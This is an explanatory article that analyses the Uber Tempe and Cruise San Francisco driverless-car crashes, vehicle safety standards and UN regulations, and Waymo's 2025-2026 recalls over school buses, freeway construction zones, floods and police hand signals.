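On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to withhold hard braking for a second while it checked the hazard. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull out of traffic. Engineers had added both the delay and the pull-over to prevent harm, and neither crash involved an intruder or a lost radio link.

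An automated driving system does all the driving within stated conditions. Uber's system was still in development, so an employee sat behind the wheel to take over when it failed, while Cruise's taxi had no one in the driver's seat.

### Tempe, second by second

Uber's car was a Volvo XC90 with added cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

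| Seconds before impact | Speed, mph | Software's category for the woman | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
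| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; no room to steer around, so the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | The employee turns the wheel |

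The slight slowing in the last two seconds was for a right turn on the planned route.

The sensors detected the woman about 350 feet ahead and tracked her until the crash, but the software wrongly predicted where she would go. It predicted each object's path from its recent positions and the usual goal of objects in its category. Whenever the category changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It could not calculate a speed from the one position it had left, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the category lasted a few tenths of a second, the software predicted that an object in the left lane categorized as a vehicle or bicycle would continue along that lane.

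At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, she would have covered about 6 metres between the first detection and the start of the delay. Two of her positions a second apart would have shown that she was heading for the car's lane, but the software kept discarding them. It also had no category for people whose goal was to cross the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

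The system recorded no sensor or system failures, which makes the Tempe crash a performance insufficiency. Uber's operations staff knew that people crossed between junctions, a situation its software could not handle. The test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and employees told investigators that they had encountered people crossing this way. Uber had trained them on a closed course, with motorised dummies, to look out for jaywalkers.

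### Why Uber delayed the brakes

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 percent of the acceleration of gravity, or applying the brakes very abruptly. The software then worked as follows:

1. For one second it withheld braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The employee could take over during that second but received no alert.
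2. If the hazard remained and braking within the limits could still prevent a collision, the software braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard merely to soften the impact.

In Tempe the delay used up all but 0.2 seconds of the available time, and the software went to the third step.

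Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Such alarms are hard to avoid when real emergencies are rare. In an invented example, a test fleet passes a million objects on or near the road, and 10 of them will lead to a collision unless the car brakes hard. The detector recognises 99 percent of the real emergencies and dismisses 99.9 percent of the harmless objects. On average it catches 9.9 of the 10 emergencies, but it also raises an alarm for about 1,000 harmless objects, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could misjudge only one harmless object in 100,000.

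If a second check before braking dismisses 99 percent of the false alarms and none of the real ones, the fleet brakes hard unnecessarily 10 times instead of 1,000. The check takes one second, during which a car going 43 miles an hour travels 63 feet.

This reasoning supports checking before braking, but it doesn't support Uber's third step, because by then the software had checked and still found a hazard. The NTSB's investigators similarly accepted that a momentary delay might be reasonable in a system under development, but found that Uber had made testing on public roads riskier by ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable.

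The limit on abrupt braking also mattered. Uber's software could increase deceleration by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the hardest braking allowed. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. If it had started braking then, under the same limit, it would have hit her at about 35 miles an hour instead of 39. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the limit to 20. With both changes, the calculated impact speed falls to about 23 miles an hour, which would have given her a much better chance of survival.

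Uber reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the delay. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result is weak evidence that false alarms wouldn't rise on a road like the one in Tempe.

### Braking for nothing

Drivers of ordinary cars have reported the opposite error, braking for no reason. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. It had received 354 complaints in nine months that the cars braked unexpectedly while their driver-assistance systems were in use, and by May 2022 the total had reached 758. Two years after opening the inquiry, the agency had neither closed it nor obtained a recall through it. The complaints don't show how often the cars brake for no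 reason, because most drivers who experience it once probably won't write to a regulator.

A driver can usually override the braking by pressing the accelerator, and can switch the assistance off with the brake pedal or a hand control. ISO 26262 counts this towards a better controllability score. But the driver has to realise within a second or so that the road ahead is clear, and the driver of the car behind cannot override the braking.

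Uber's record may help explain why its engineers worried about hard braking. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not report how many followed sudden braking, and rear-end collisions are common in any traffic, so the figure is only suggestive evidence of a braking problem.

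### The employee behind the wheel

Uber relied on its employee to correct the software's more dangerous error, failing to brake. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive person would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start to respond. From 6 seconds to 1 second before impact, the employee was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account with a video service streamed a television show throughout the trip. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

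Uber had removed other protections, each for a reason that made sense on its own. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car had a second employee, who made notes on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and had one person both monitor the car and make the notes, which let it run more cars. It had cameras facing the employees but seldom reviewed the recordings. In those it reviewed between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 employees breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them.

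Uber also turned off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on and 20 variations in how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reached a similar result with a real car and a dummy. After the crash, Uber's engineers removed the conflicts by moving their radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system should have priority.

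The NTSB named the employee's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. This ranking is hard to reconcile with the agency's own review of the research, which found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. Boeing had at least tested whether pilots could handle the MCAS fault, though without the accompanying alarms. Uber rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown whether its employees watched the road.

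### San Francisco: the stop and the pull-over

In the Cruise crash, a driver in the next lane, one car length ahead of the robotaxi, struck a woman and threw her into its path. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports the findings of Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to find the technical causes. The robotaxi's sensors detected the first collision, and the car slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it also hit the woman. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident.

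The robotaxi then stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software classified the impact as a side collision and began to pull over with the woman pinned beneath the car. It dragged her 20 feet and caused severe injuries, though she survived. If the car had stayed where it was, investigators would probably have remembered the crash as one in which a human driver was mainly at fault.

Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, lists three errors that Exponent identified. The software did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's own location wrong. Detecting her location correctly would have been enough to keep the car still.

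The car was trying to reach what designers of driverless cars call a minimal risk condition, the stable, usually stopped, state that an automated vehicle seeks when it cannot or should not continue. The best place to stop depends on what has happened. After a scrape along the side, pulling over is sensible because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause a second collision or block an ambulance. If someone may be under the car, any movement is dangerous. Cruise's software chose between pulling over and staying still by classifying the collision when its information about the surroundings was least reliable.

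Both crashes involved what Leveson calls unsafe control actions. Uber's software failed to command hard braking, and Cruise's software commanded a pull-over that would have been right after many other collisions. Engineers who analyse only normal driving commands, and assume the fallback is always safe, will not look for cases where pulling over does harm.

A more cautious rule would compare what the sensors had just tracked with what they could still detect. If a pedestrian was directly in front of the car and the software can no longer locate her, her disappearance is not evidence that the way is clear. The software could keep the car still until a person had checked. This would leave more cars stopped in traffic after minor collisions, which the pull-over was meant to prevent.

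On 7 November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Its filing, quoted by NHTSA, said that after certain collisions the car might "attempt to pull over out of traffic instead of remaining stationary", including after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise estimated that, without the repair, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years.

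### What Cruise told the regulators

The day after the crash, Cruise met officials and played, or tried to play, a video that included the pull-over. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that Cruise staff did not point out the dragging aloud, even though transmission problems kept some officials from seeing it. Fortune adds that some early messages to regulators said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman.

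The omission mattered for safety as well as for trust, because the defect lay entirely in the part of the incident that Cruise left out. Anyone who knew only about the first few seconds could reasonably conclude that the collision was unavoidable and that the software needed no urgent change.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and cited the failure to disclose the dragging as one reason, according to Cruise. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives, cancelled its expansion and laid off 24 percent of its employees, Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports.

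Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct. The firm criticised the company's response but said the evidence it had reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that both Cruise and GM were clients of the firm, and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. He also noted that Cruise did describe the dragging in a later written report to NHTSA.

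The authorities eventually took a harsher view than the law firm. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. It also agreed with federal prosecutors to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. That December, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

Most of what the public knows about the technical details of the crash still comes from the company's own consultants. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had to base his analysis on the law firm's 109-page report and a redacted 86-page version of Exponent's study.

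### ISO 21448: looking for situations the car cannot handle

ISO published a preliminary version of ISO 21448, its standard for performance insufficiencies, in 2019 and the full standard in 2022, so Uber could not have used either before the 2018 Tempe crash. Under the standard, engineers look for limitations in the design and for "triggering conditions", the circumstances that turn a limitation into dangerous behaviour. They sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them. They change the design or restrict its use until the remaining risk from known hazards is acceptable, and they search for unknown hazards with analysis, simulation and road tests until they have good grounds to think few remain.

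A team that followed this process honestly would very probably have found the hazard in Tempe. People were known to cross between junctions, and the engineers would have had to record that the software had no such goal for pedestrians. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, which includes a bored employee looking at a phone. But the team might still have missed the changes of category. If it had tested only with a dummy that the software easily recognised as a pedestrian, the software would have kept the dummy's history and the car might have braked in time. The team would have had to test with someone who looked a little like several things at once, such as a woman pushing a bicycle.

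The Cruise hazard was harder to find. It required one collision to cause another, a wrong classification, and a person whom the sensors could no longer locate. Few teams would encounter that sequence through road testing alone, but they could find it by asking when pulling over would hurt someone. One obvious answer is when a person is under the car, and the engineers could then work out how the software might fail to detect that person.

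### UL 4600: arguing that the whole car is safe

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL published in 2020, sets out how to build and assess a safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. Koopman led the drafting. Developers must address long lists of hazards and common mistakes in the safety case, which an independent assessor then checks. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a driving test that every car must pass, and US federal law doesn't require anyone to follow it.

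While the standard was awaiting approval, the NTSB noted that it was aimed at production vehicles and would not offer comprehensive guidance for testing prototypes, so it would not have fitted the Tempe car well. If it had been applied anyway, Uber would have had to state in writing that its employees would brake in time, and provide evidence for that claim. An assessor who asked for a sample of the cabin recordings could have quickly found the phone use.

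For Cruise, the claim might have been that the car reaches a minimal risk condition after any collision. An assessor would ask how the car identifies the type of collision and what happens if it misidentifies it. The second question could have revealed the danger of pulling over, provided that somebody considered the case of a person lying under the car.

### The UN regulation adopted in 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It adopted two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, a company that sells vehicle cybersecurity, UN Regulation No. 185 allows an authority in one country to approve a type of vehicle and other countries to recognise the approval. Global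 Technical Regulation No. 26 contains the same technical requirements, but each country has to bring them into its own law.

The secretary of the UN working party told AFP that he expected Regulation No. 185 to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News. Until then, no manufacturer can hold an approval under it. In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, NHTSA is consulting until July 2027 on voluntary guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and on behaviour after a crash.

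According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting explained that the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. Connected Automated Driving reports that the January 2026 draft required a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver".

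Both cars would have failed that comparison. An attentive driver could have stopped in Tempe, and a careful driver who had just hit somebody in San Francisco would have got out and looked before moving. The comparison is useful because it does not depend on which sensor or category was at fault, but an assessor can apply it only to situations somebody has thought to examine. Approval under the regulation would also have come too late for the Tempe car, a prototype with an employee at the wheel, because manufacturers seek approval for finished vehicle types.

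The UN texts call the fallback state a "mitigated risk condition", which makes it clearer than "minimal" does that some risk remains. How the rule should work is still unsettled. A British paper of September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, raises open questions about how to define this condition, how to assess its risks and what duties apply once a car has reached it. The paper includes collisions among the possible triggers. Another British paper identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that had no matching provision for assessing them. An assessor might therefore have had good reason to ask about Cruise's pull-over, but no agreed procedure for judging the answer.

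### A persuasive case with a hazard missing

UL 4600 and the UN rules both depend on a safety case written by the developer. Critics, including Leveson, argue that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. They may write hundreds of pages of sound argument about the hazards they listed and still miss one. A reader who checks the argument for weak steps won't find the missing hazard, because none of the steps deal with it.

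In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote it had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft, and that a general belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined their work.

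Supporters of safety cases can reply that a fixed test has the same gap, because its designers can't test for a hazard they haven't imagined either. A safety case at least shows outsiders what the developer considered. It works best when reviewers start from a possible harm, such as a person under a moving car, and look for where the document addresses it. If they only check whether each argument follows from its evidence, they will approve a document like the Nimrod's.

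Monitoring cars in service can reveal risks that everyone missed earlier. A European Commission paper from October 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, reports tests of simple warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure, distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Because crashes are rare, it would still flag far more harmless moments than dangerous ones, and people would have to sort through them. It would also have missed both the crossing in Tempe and the pull-over in San Francisco, because neither involved following another vehicle too closely.

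Investigators must also be able to work out what went wrong. In Tempe they could follow the changing categories because Uber's software detected, classified and predicted in separate stages and recorded each one. Some newer systems use a single learned model for everything from perception to decisions. Japan warned the UN group in October 2026 that such systems can make it hard to reproduce a failure or find its cause after an accident.

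## Waymo in 2025 and 2026: conflicting goals, repeated recalls and a strong crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, filed five safety recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. Its cars had driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes, and one had pulled into an intersection where a police officer had told it to wait. Over the same period, Waymo published figures showing that its cars had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A company can have both repeated recalls and a low crash rate, because behaviour that seldom ends in a crash has little effect on crash figures.

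### Why the cars drove past stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained the cause in the recall notice it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The sequence was roughly this:

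1. The car slowed or stopped for the school bus, as it should.
2. The software also had a goal of not holding up "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses.
3. While the car waited, the software predicted what the vehicles around it were about to do. From those predictions it sometimes calculated that the car was in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The software put clearing the way ahead of waiting, so the car drove on past the stop arm.

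Both goals are sensible. A taxi that blocks a city bus from pulling out delays everyone on board. But a school bus with its lights flashing isn't about to leave, so a car that waits for it doesn't delay it.

The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the new predictions triggered the old rule at school buses. Programmers call this a regression, an update that breaks something that used to work. This one would have been hard to catch by testing only the changed part. The new predictions may well have been more accurate on average, and engineers had no obvious reason to recheck a rule they had not touched. To catch the fault, they would have had to test the whole car at a stopped bus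 long enough for the software to reverse its first decision.

The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then kept going. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October, after a similar incident in Georgia. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

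The update reversed the ranking, so staying stopped for a school bus now comes before clearing the way for an emergency vehicle. The two goals still conflict, and a Waymo stopped for a school bus will presumably now hold up an ambulance behind it while the children cross.

Waymo did not immediately call the update a recall. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it planned to file one. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, noted that the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents and that the district wanted the cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) says the district reported five incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software. Some of the cars involved may not yet have received the update,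 since Waymo installed it in stages. The company believed its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers did.

### The remote assistant who answered "No"

At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software then sent a question to Waymo's remote assistance staff, who advise the cars but do not steer them: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

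The November update could not have prevented this, because no rule about priority vehicles was involved. The car had stopped and its software had sent the right query. A recall usually fixes one cause of a hazard, but a car can pass a school bus for several reasons.

Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo moved. Waymo's comparison with human drivers therefore sets a low standard. It still matters to the children if the alternative to a Waymo is a driver who would not have stopped at all.

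If a remote assistant wrongly says a school bus's signals are on, the car waits longer than it needs to, but if the assistant wrongly says they are off, the car may drive into children. Designers could therefore require more evidence for "No" than for "Yes", for example by having a second assistant confirm each "No". If assistants wrongly answered "No" to one question in 1,000 and the fleet sent 10,000 such questions in a school year, cars would wrongly pass 10 buses a year. A second assistant who erred just as rarely and independently would reduce that to one bus in 100 years. In practice, both assistants would probably be looking at the same video, with the same glare on the lights, so the improvement would be much smaller.

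The NTSB is investigating this incident together with others in Austin, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

### Whether the school-bus repair worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect) covering 2,895 Waymo cars. NHTSA's stated reason was that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

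NHTSA's finding that most of the Waymo school bus incidents it counted came after the software fix is weaker evidence that the fix failed than it sounds. The first known case came only about eight weeks before the update was finished, whereas schools were open for about 35 weeks between the end of the update and the start of NHTSA's query. With invented counts of 20 incidents in the first period and 25 in the second, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to about 0.7. The blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the real total is hidden in the public version of NHTSA's filing.

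Waymo's reply is also incomplete, because a car can pass a bus without getting a ticket. Still, the 12 earlier citations came in about seven weeks, and at that rate Waymo should have received about 34 in the 20 or so school weeks after March. Having none suggests real improvement, provided that the police and the schools were still issuing citations. The recall's remedy may not have caused the improvement, because Waymo changed its software again over the winter and spring, as it routinely does, and those later changes may have done more.

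### Thirteen drives into freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working.

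Waymo gave two causes in the notice for the recall that followed, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software sometimes did not recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding "other freeway hazards". The second cause is another conflict between sensible goals. Waymo did not say which hazards it meant, but they could include fast traffic beside a car whose lane is about to end and a truck close behind it. Braking would then risk a rear-end collision, and merging would risk a sideswipe. If the software gave those risks a lot of weight and the cones very little, it would rate the empty lane behind the cones as the safest place to go.

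This defect was probably present from the start rather than introduced by a later update. Waymo listed the affected software as going back to March 2022, long before it carried the public on freeways, so the defect may have gone unnoticed until enough cars encountered closures. Waymo's April measures seem to have been aimed mainly at closures it could learn about in advance, and would have done little to help a car that misjudged the cones in front of it.

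All 13 entries happened on just three days, as one would expect of a design error that every car in the fleet shares.

One of the passengers in May, Elliot Slade, was riding home from San Mateo to San Francisco with his fiancée. He said that the car sped up as it entered the construction lane and that police chased it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The Washington Times (2026) quotes his account of trying to get help at what he said was 70 miles an hour: "You can't jump into the seat. No one was picking up." His intent was clear, but he had no way to make the car follow it. The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood, where a company representative called. Waymo later offered the couple three free rides worth up to $40 each. Only Slade's account supports the speed and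 the unanswered calls, but Waymo confirmed in its own filing that its cars could enter these zones and drive "at speed".

On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo also let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

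### The autumn closures and California's freeway ban

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in the spring. Waymo had more cars by then and had added freeway service in Austin, so the rate per mile may have fallen, but clearly not by enough.

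Two of the incidents attracted particular attention. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The police were holding back traffic by driving slowly across all the lanes, which they call a traffic break. The Waymo briefly used the shoulder before the police blocked that too.

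California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Its spokesman said they had repeatedly entered areas where construction crews were working, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department stressed that the November incidents came after Waymo's corrective action in the spring. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

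On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes. It covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet, with the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company was still working on a remedy and said that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit. At the end of November, the only measure in place was to keep the cars off freeways, except for test drives with a specialist at the wheel. California will lift its ban once Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

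Freeways also make remote assistance much less useful. Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, pointed out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways* (2026) that delays in communication become a serious problem at 70 miles an hour. At that speed a car covers about 103 feet a second, so if an assistant needs 10 seconds to look at the video and reply, the car travels more than 1,000 feet, possibly through the cones and well into the construction zone. The car in Austin could stand still while it waited for an answer, but stopping in a freeway lane to wait creates a new danger.

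### A stop signal that lapsed when the officer was out of view

The second recall of 19 November dealt with police officers directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, on the car enthusiasts' site AutoSpies, describes the crash behind it, on 8 May 2026. A Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies isn't a strong source for such detail, but Waymo's own statement supports the main point, that the car had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer.

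Waymo's software seems to have applied an officer's order to stop only while it could see the officer, although such an order remains in force until the officer changes it. Uber's car in Tempe had a similar weakness, since its software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it changed her category. In both cases the software lost information it had already collected that was still valid.

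A car that remembers an officer's order for longer could block the intersection indefinitely if the officer finishes and walks away behind a truck, because it would keep waiting for a new signal. The software therefore needs a rule for when an order expires, for example after confirmation from a remote assistant or once other cars are flowing steadily in the car's direction.

Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, so all the cars had the repair before the public heard of the recall.

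### What a recall adds

American manufacturers must report a safety defect to NHTSA even if they have already repaired it, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains. The article reports that Waymo issued a recall in 2025, months after updating its software, because its cars had hit gates and chains in at least seven low-speed crashes. The June 2026 recall was the company's sixth, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, so the November pair would be its seventh and eighth.

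Recall counts are a poor measure of how dangerous the cars are. A company that monitors its fleet closely will find more defects than one that doesn't, and counting recalls against it would discourage it from looking. Waymo also owns all its cars, so it can update them within days, whereas private owners sometimes never get a recalled car repaired.

But a recall leaves the manufacturer to judge its own repair. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing had to satisfy the FAA before the aircraft could carry passengers again. Waymo returned to freeways on 25 June after its own committees reviewed the problem, a week before the date on the version of the recall notice that describes the finished remedy. NHTSA can open a query afterwards, as it did for the school buses, but by then the cars have been driving with the repair for months. The California ban put the burden of proof on Waymo. According to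 Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the department did this by changing the company's permit to operate in the state.

The flood recall followed much the same pattern as the freeway recalls. In April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio at about 40 miles an hour, and the water swept it away. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. NHTSA noted that, as an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps. In May, videos showed two of its cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and Waymo suspended service in cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee. It had hoped to repair the software without interrupting service, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi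 operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

Waymo first tried to keep its cars away from floods and freeway hazards by using better maps, forecasts or closure lists, but the cars soon encountered both again. Such measures can only help when somebody already knows that a road is closed or under water.

### Cars that stop and stay stopped

A driverless car can also act against its passengers and the people around it by not moving. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights in much of the city, and Waymos stopped in the streets. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm, and that the outage produced more requests than its staff could answer promptly.

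The staff could easily have handled an occasional dark signal, but one event affected hundreds of intersections at once. Suppose a company has 50 assistants who each take 20 seconds per request, so together they can handle 150 requests a minute. If 300 a minute arrive, the queue grows by 150 every minute, and after 10 minutes a new request waits 10 minutes for an answer. Meanwhile, each waiting car blocks traffic, possibly including other Waymos. Engineers who assumed that cars would ask for help independently would have hired far too few people.

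A driverless car's usual fallback is to stop, but this can be unsafe when others need the road. After a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, video showed a Waymo blocking an ambulance near the scene.

### Avride and Tesla's Cybercab

In May 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry into Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber in Dallas. Avride's cars had been in 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin since the start of December, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. On video, investigators saw the cars merge into other vehicles, fail to slow for vehicles ahead and hit stationary objects. The agency cited "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

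Those are failures of ordinary driving. A person was monitoring the Avride car in all 16 crashes, which is further evidence that a human monitor is a weak backup. Waymo's recalls mostly concern rarer situations in which the software faced conflicting rules.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the car launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. The car had almost no driving record by then, and an inquiry that early can examine the design and the company's preparations but hardly any results.

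### How Waymo's crashes compare with those of human drivers

Waymo claimed in June 2026 that, compared with human drivers, its cars had 92 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. By September, the company's figure was 95 percent.

In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. They used crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, covering 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no one at the wheel through January 2025. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury-causing crashes with other vehicles than human drivers did (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99 percent), and 91 percent fewer that set off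 an airbag (76 to 98 percent). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

The authors worked for Waymo, and the company supplied the mileage data. But outsiders can check the crash reports, and a Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data also found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because the company had put more cars on the road.

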